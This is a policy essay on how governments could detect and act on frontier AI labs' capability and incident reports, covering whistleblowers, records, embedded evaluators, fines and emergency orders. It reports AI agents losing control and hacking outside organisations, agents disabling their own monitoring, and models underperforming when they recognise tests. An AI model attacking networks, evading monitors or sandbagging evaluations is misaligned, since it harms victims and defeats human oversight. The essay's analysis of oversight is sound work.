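OpenAI was also slow to find out about the attack itself. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's own claim that it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government website as well. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations during tests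 going back to April, so the earliest of those events was not announced for at least three months.

Incidents are probably easier to detect than capability milestones, unless a company advertises the milestone. An incident usually has a victim, who has evidence and a reason to complain. A model that learns to do a researcher's work harms nobody immediately, so no outsider would report it.

California obtained a number through legal pressure, but little else. Bonta served a subpoena on September 30, and by mid-November his office complained that OpenAI had answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. He sued under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of seeking penalties under SB 53, possibly because SB 53 treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone is hurt.

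METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of what a short visit can establish. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit, had two days on site and later got four more, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They reconstructed how about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how their test was scored. But there was far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later said that the AI agents' analysis often missed key details or was wrong, and that there were no good approaches yet for understanding what a large group of agents is trying to do.

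The investigators could explain much of an attack that everybody already knew about, but six days studying that one attack could not have shown them how many others there were.

### Employees who speak up

In 2024 Ball was relying on there being enough whistleblowers among the roughly 250 people who matter most at the companies. The odds that someone reveals an unreported result depend heavily on how many people know about it. If each of them independently has a 1 percent chance of telling a regulator, the chance that at least one does is 92 percent when 250 people know and 18 percent when 20 people know. A company can therefore greatly lower its risk of detection by restricting who sees test results, which it may want to do for ordinary security reasons anyway.

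Fear also makes it less likely that anyone will speak. If it cuts each person's chance of speaking from 1 percent to a quarter of 1 percent, the chance that at least one of 250 people speaks falls from 92 percent to 47 percent. These figures assume that people decide independently, but in practice they watch what happens to colleagues who spoke.

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in the autumn that OpenAI had fired three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed that OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but the effect on other staff may be much the same either way. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would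 search their phones. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, took the firings as proof that self-policing is dangerous. He helps AI whistleblowers, so he was unlikely to side with the company, but the concern that staff are afraid to speak doesn't depend on his account.

SB 53 already protects employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it is breaking the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

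This leaves three gaps for a disclosure rule. A researcher who helped train the model may not hold the kind of job that is protected. Employees are not protected if they tell outside evaluators or journalists, and Balesni and Korbak say they lost their jobs over contact with evaluators. And SB 53 does not require developers to report milestones, so an employee who revealed one would have to show that it was dangerous. A new law could close all three gaps by protecting anyone who tells the regulator, or an evaluator the regulator has approved, that a required notice was not filed. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect workers across the industry who report serious dangers or violations of federal law.

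Whistleblowers are best at exposing hidden results, because someone has seen the result and knows the company withheld it. An employee who only thinks the company interpreted a result too generously has a weaker case, and may reasonably decide that reporting it isn't worth risking their career.

### Records and computing bills

A rule could require developers to keep three things for investigators who arrive months later: a list of the tests planned for each model, the raw results, and a copy of each version tested. Comparing the list with the results would reveal tests that nobody ran. The raw results would let a second person judge an ambiguous score. The saved copies would let an examiner retest an old model with better methods, which may be the only way to discover afterwards that it had underperformed in the original tests.

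Storage would be cheap. Cloud storage commonly costs around $20 per terabyte per month, so if each copy takes up a terabyte, a hundred copies would cost about $2,000 a month. Security is a bigger concern, because every saved copy is another that could be stolen.

Records also have to be safe from the models. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta's lawsuit noted OpenAI's report from early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A developer with that problem could lose evidence without anyone intending to hide it. Developers should store logs that matter for reporting where their own agents cannot change or delete them.

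A regulator could look for a missing report by comparing a cloud provider's bills with the developer's list of models. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips if each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and the provider would know that such a run had happened. If a month of heavy computing had produced no declared model, the regulator could ask what it was for.

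Compute records are mostly useful for helping an examiner decide where to look. Heavy computing use with no matching report might have an innocent explanation, since training runs fail and experiments also use a lot of chips. The records also wouldn't show what a model could do, and further training can add major abilities with a fraction of the original compute. If a developer owns its data centres, the regulator has no outside provider to ask for records.

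The same goes for outside signs, such as the spending chart Willison used to guess when OpenAI's staff gained access to GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders get better evidence once a model is released, because anyone can test it. A regulator could then ask when the developer's saved copies of the model first reached the level that customers were seeing. This would expose a late report about a released model, but not about a model the company never sold.

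### Auditors and evaluators inside the companies

An outside auditor usually works from what the company provides. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it relied on non-public evidence from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. An auditor with this evidence can tell when a company has interpreted its results too favorably, and probably when it has omitted a test. The auditor is less likely to detect a determined effort to deceive, because the company supplies all of this evidence.

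The company can also have material removed from what the auditor publishes. In a footnote to its review of how OpenAI tested its open-weight models, METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI had asked it to remove one reference to a confidential draft. The passage was about OpenAI's response to METR's request for clear criteria for OpenAI's capability thresholds. METR's conclusions did not change, but readers lost a detail about the criteria that a disclosure rule would depend on.

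Embedded evaluators are meant to do better because they work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that the usual test of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let such evaluators in, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since implemented the idea very differently.

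| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR as colleagues | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI if others approach it | Approved researchers |
| Internal information | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except model architecture, customer data and legally privileged material | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
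| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Redactions allowed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions allowed; nothing about internal-only models |

The Anthropic terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so Anthropic seems to have made concessions during the talks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

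METR has already done the kind of check a disclosure rule needs. In October, it drew on Anthropic's own evidence to assess how fast the company's research was moving, and reached a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic had in August, though the two estimates use different baselines.

OpenAI's arrangements would be much less useful for this purpose. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, could not publish a finding that an unreleased model had reached a milestone. The full report would go only to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refuses. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently,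 but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Slack is one of the first places a surprising test result would appear, and Anthropic used its own Slack messages to rate how much research Claude leads. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

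The assessors at OpenAI are also working on other questions, and nobody has the job of checking whether the company has announced everything its models can do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, all about whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether anyone would notice. METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so a milestone in another run would fall outside its remit. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

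In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) was pleased that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to, but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, although a pilot is a reasonable way to start if the next round is broader, as Transluce says both sides intend.

#### Who pays, and who can insist

Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison works for access, but the law requires banks to accept examiners, while Anthropic accepted METR voluntarily. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators need resources and that their findings must influence real decisions.

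The evaluators also differ in how they are funded. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and equipment. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so evaluators can find money elsewhere, at least while donors are interested.

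Government examiners would have legal power but may lack expertise. In their report on California's law, Ziosi and colleagues accept that the state still has to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure officials get enough information on serious incidents. The pool of experts is small, as the report's list of contributors shows. One has since joined the state office that receives SB 53 reports, another has joined Anthropic, and Ball, who was on the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Instead of building a large staff, a regulator could appoint outside evaluators and give them the legal right to enter a developer's premises, interview its staff in private, and report their findings to the regulator regardless of their contracts. METR's October proposal to developers included private staff interviews.

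#### When the model is the problem

A model that underperforms on tests is the hardest case, because the company and its auditor may run the same test and get the same misleading result. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which Apollo lists among the limits of outside evaluation. The most practical check is to compare test scores with everyday use. If a model scores poorly on research tasks but staff routinely trust it with several days of work, someone should ask why. Embedded evaluators and employees are well placed to notice this, unlike a regulator reading quarterly reports. ARI's exemption for errors that a developer corrects in good faith would suit this case.

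### The price of silence

A company that cared only about money would stay silent if it gained more from silence than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A developer with a revenue run rate of $65 billion a year takes in about $124,000 a minute and would cover SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million in about eight minutes. If regulators caught one missing report in four, the expected fine for hiding one would be at most $250,000, or about two minutes of revenue.

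| Maximum penalty | Time to earn it back | Expected cost if regulators catch one in four |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; New York for a first violation) | 8 minutes | $250,000 |
| $3 million (New York for later violations) | 24 minutes | $750,000 |
| $91 million (FRONTIER Act bill, if a daily penalty ran for 91 days) | 12 hours | About $23 million |
| $1.95 billion (EU, 3 percent of turnover) | 11 days | About $490 million |

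The gain from silence is much harder to estimate. Suppose a few months' secrecy about automated research protected a lead worth 1 percent of a year's revenue, or $650 million. With a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $2.6 billion to outweigh that gain on average. The EU's maximum penalty would be enough if regulators caught at least one case in three, while the FRONTIER Act's would be too small even if they caught every case. The 1 percent is invented, but the real gain would have to be hundreds of times smaller for an American state fine to deter anyone by itself.

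California's lawsuit has the same problem. The state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as a single violation, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, which could greatly raise the total. The state is also asking for orders that would change how OpenAI works and for any profits from the alleged practices. Those would matter far more to the company than the fines.

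Companies have other reasons to report. A developer could lose far more than the amount of any fine if investors, customers or its own researchers caught it lying. For many abilities, a company would also lose by staying silent because it wants the publicity, though this is unlikely to be true of automated research.

Raising the fine and raising the chance of detection have the same effect on the expected penalty, but only detection gives officials the information they wanted. Very large fines might also make companies more reluctant to test. Lawmakers could instead put individual executives at risk of punishment. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report can face up to 20 years in prison. A disclosure law could require a named executive to certify every quarter that the company had run the required tests and had no unreported milestone.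 Certification would do little about an ambiguous result that the executive honestly misread. But the executive would have a strong reason to ask the testing team what it had found before signing, and a team member who knew the answer could show that the executive had been told.

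## What could be done with the information?

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer reports that AI now leads half of its research, up from a quarter two months earlier, and that staff are reviewing a shrinking share of the work. Nobody has been hurt. Someone in government has to read the report, check whether it is accurate and decide what to do. In late 2026 the US government was poorly equipped to do any of these things.

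### Reading and checking the report

Most of the federal proposals would send the report to the Commerce Department, where the staff best able to understand it work at CAISI, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported in November that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head. In April one director lost the job within days, and his successor resigned after a few months.

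Two former officials also told AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the centre might alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Both could happen. A short route to the president would speed up a decision on the March report, but an official who wanted to avoid that decision could soften the staff's conclusions on the way.

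The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants Congress to give the centre at least $84 million a year, roughly the British level. IFP had earlier paired that budget with 184 staff, or about $457,000 per person. At that rate, $10 million pays for about 22 people. If five developers filed quarterly, they would have 20 long filings a year to check, as well as urgent reports, while continuing to test models.

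The centre may get more money. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that House Republicans hoped to pass a bill before the new Congress begins that would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

Staff also need access. IFP wants the centre to station its own people inside frontier companies and to have a direct line to a cabinet-level or senior White House official. ARI's blueprint would let the regulator examine a developer whenever a filing warranted it, or send an accredited private verifier to inspect its internal records. For the March report, an examiner could check the claim that AI leads half the research against the computing logs, then sample the outputs that company staff had supposedly reviewed.

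Under ARI's plan, the examiner's findings could lead to stricter reporting duties for the company or show that it had broken its own safety framework. They would also inform the next revision of federal safety standards. Most reports would probably have only these results, with no emergency and no order to stop.

### What officials can already do

The government has already used export control law to restrict an AI model after a private warning. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Hadas Gold, CNN, 2026) reports that the June shutdown of Anthropic's models began when a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra protections for public use. The government barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers.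 The company argued that the workarounds were simple and that other public models had similar ones.

Commerce issued the order on June 12 and withdrew it on June 30. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity to it. So one private report led within weeks to a new reporting promise, although no court had weighed the evidence.

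Because the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, a similar order could probably cover a model that a company uses only for research. But it would be a clumsy response to the March report, because it would remove foreign researchers from the project and leave the AI agents running, possibly with fewer people supervising them.

### ARI's emergency order

ARI proposes an AI-specific power that would let senior officials in offices named by statute, advised by technical staff, order a developer to halt the development, internal use or release of a model. They could also require particular safeguards or recall a model already in use.

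The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force while the court ruled on an expedited schedule, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Its decision could be appealed.

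The deadline would also put pressure on the government. An order issued at 6 p.m. on a Friday would lapse at 6 p.m. on Monday, so the government's lawyers would have one working day to file. Under this rule, Commerce would have had to go to court by June 15 to keep Anthropic's models restricted. Instead, Anthropic had to wait 18 days for officials to change their minds.

The March report would probably not justify an emergency order, because fast research is not in itself a severe harm. The government would need more, such as an examiner's finding that the company's agents had disabled their monitoring and were attacking outside networks. ARI would require examiners to report imminent dangers immediately if neither federal standards nor the company's framework covered them, and such a finding could support an order.

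ARI expects these orders to be needed rarely, because every safety framework would have to state the conditions under which the company must stop. If the company and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would stop until they settled the dispute. This default could matter more than the emergency power, since it would apply before anyone could prove imminent harm. It would also give the regulator a lot of leverage, because the company would lose money every day that work was stopped. Congress should therefore set a deadline for settling disputes.

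### Moving resources away from the riskiest research

IFP proposes a response between doing nothing and ordering a halt. The government would set thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to create severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff out of that research. These could go to serving customers, building new applications, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences against them.

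If a company used 60 percent of its chips for research, and half of those for automated work on making models more capable, moving a third of that automated work elsewhere would free 10 percent of its chips. To tell whether this had happened, officials would need a breakdown of computing use before and after, much like ARI's quarterly filings. The breakdown would have to cover the whole company, since work can shift to another model, as it did at OpenAI in August.

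IFP gives a few sample thresholds, which it presents only as illustrations:

- AI systems improve by more than a set amount over a given period.
- An AI system finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption.
- Incidents caused by misaligned models add up to a set level of harm.

CAISI would develop the thresholds in guidelines, with advice from developers, chip companies and outside evaluators. IFP does not think automation has advanced far enough for anyone to apply them yet. In a shorter version of the plan, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues add that they are not certain the benefits of slowing AI research outweigh the downsides. They chose measures they think would be worthwhile even if automated research turned out to pose little danger.

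IFP wants companies to publish much more about automated research, including how often people review AI's work and how far internal models are ahead of public ones, but it advises against a law requiring them to. It would limit public mandates to matters such as risk management and the documents that describe how a model should behave. This creates a problem for its plan, because the thresholds might depend on figures that companies could withhold, and a company approaching a threshold would have the most reason to stop publishing.

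Confidential reports to the government could fill that gap, and IFP speaks well of Moran's bill, which would require some. The provision IFP quotes covers an internal model that has shown "when unprompted" that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. Read literally, this leaves out a model that automates research because its developer told it to, as in the March example. Congress could fix that by deleting "when unprompted".

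### What the employees asked for

On July 28, 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the full text, which had 1,224 signatures at the time. The signatories warned that automated research might accelerate AI development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wanted industry, government and society to have the option of buying time. Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

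The AI workers wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune that they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers*). Each company worries that if it slows down alone, a less cautious rival will overtake it.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki signed it. Dean Ball, who had just joined OpenAI, also signed and wrote that failing to plan how to slow down would be negligent. Kokotajlo responded by raising his estimate of the chances of a good outcome. By one count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, the signatories made up only about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, although many were senior.

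The option to slow down would be useless without information from inside the companies. Governments would need to know that research was accelerating before they could decide to use it, and each company would want proof that its rivals were slowing down too. Capability reports could reveal the acceleration and supply part of that proof, at least for American companies. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed, wanted to start with more transparency about training, internal deployment and the pace of progress. He argued that the public and policymakers can't make democratic decisions without the necessary information.

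Outsiders can't yet check the letter's main warning. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests suggested progress had sped up with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August. Either could be right, since they use different measurements. Regular reports from several companies, based on common definitions, would help settle the question.

### What disclosure has achieved in other fields

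No capability disclosure rule has been in force long enough to study its effects, so the best evidence comes from disclosure laws on pollution, data breaches and drinking water.

Since 1987, the US Toxics Release Inventory has required factories to report how much of certain chemicals they release each year. Congress created it after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The law did not require factories to pollute less, but reported releases fell by nearly half over roughly the next decade. Other environmental rules became stricter in the same period, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the reporting.

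Studies of individual companies give better evidence. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the government first published the figures. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

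But some of the reported improvement may not have been real. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from factories falling below the reporting threshold. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared companies' figures with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported cuts did not always appear in the readings.

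Data breach disclosure laws had a smaller measured effect. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 across US states, which adopted these laws at different times. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no significant effect.

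Disclosure worked better for drinking water. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) covers 517 Massachusetts water suppliers from 1990 to 2003. After a federal rule required the larger suppliers to mail customers an annual water quality report, their violations fell by 30 to 44 percent. These suppliers already had to meet legally enforceable standards, so the reports added public pressure to existing rules.

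These results apply only partly to AI. Someone whose data has been stolen can freeze their credit, but a member of the public who reads that AI leads half of a company's research can do little except complain to a politician. Disclosing a model's hacking ability is closer to the data breach case, because network defenders can act on a warning.

Investors punished companies for pollution, but they may reward an AI developer for automating its research. Publishing only how much of its research a developer has automated could therefore encourage more automation. A low rate of human review is more like a pollution figure, since a company would be embarrassed by it and could improve it. ARI would publish company summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight, because it considers that information less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. The pollution evidence also supports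 that choice.

The problems with the pollution data apply more directly to AI disclosure. There are too few developers for the statistical comparisons researchers made between thousands of factories, and a company could keep its reported figures just below a threshold. Officials would need to inspect the underlying records instead of relying on reported trends.

### Would reports achieve too little, or too much?

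Even if a developer filed an accurate report every quarter, those with the power to intervene might do nothing, much as happens with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. Some groups therefore want to combine reporting with enforcement. Lau and colleagues describe a plan by the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, that would require incident reports and give the government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

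Supporters can reply that reports often have to come first, because legislators rarely create strong powers without evidence that they are needed. The June export order also shows that an alarmed government can find powers it already has. A report could prompt action that needs no new law, such as warning network defenders or holding congressional hearings. But I would not rely on this reply if officials had no right to examine the company, because a report they couldn't check would be weak grounds for a hearing and weaker grounds for a court order.

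Other critics fear that frightening reports would lead to bad laws. In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, Daniel Castro argues that there is no empirical basis for putting a number on the chance that AI will exterminate humanity, and that a frightening scenario is not evidence that the scenario is likely. He also thinks more capable AI could help researchers find vulnerabilities and test safeguards, so slowing AI development might make people less safe. A report that research had doubled in speed could lead Congress to restrict all AI development, even if the danger came from one company's poor supervision.

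This is a real risk, but politicians are already proposing pauses and bans without such reports. Castro himself supports testing, monitoring and research to reduce uncertainty, and regular reports would add to the evidence these produce. Routine reports would also make an alarming one easier to interpret, because officials would know what normal growth looked like.

The government could reduce the risk of a hasty response by deciding in advance what it would do with a report like the one in March. IFP thinks the main value of its proposed guidelines is getting government and industry to plan for the day after a sudden jump in capabilities. A regulator could give its staff an invented report and ask them to decide what to do within four days. If they couldn't agree on which records to request or who could sign an order, they would have time to fix that before a real report arrived.
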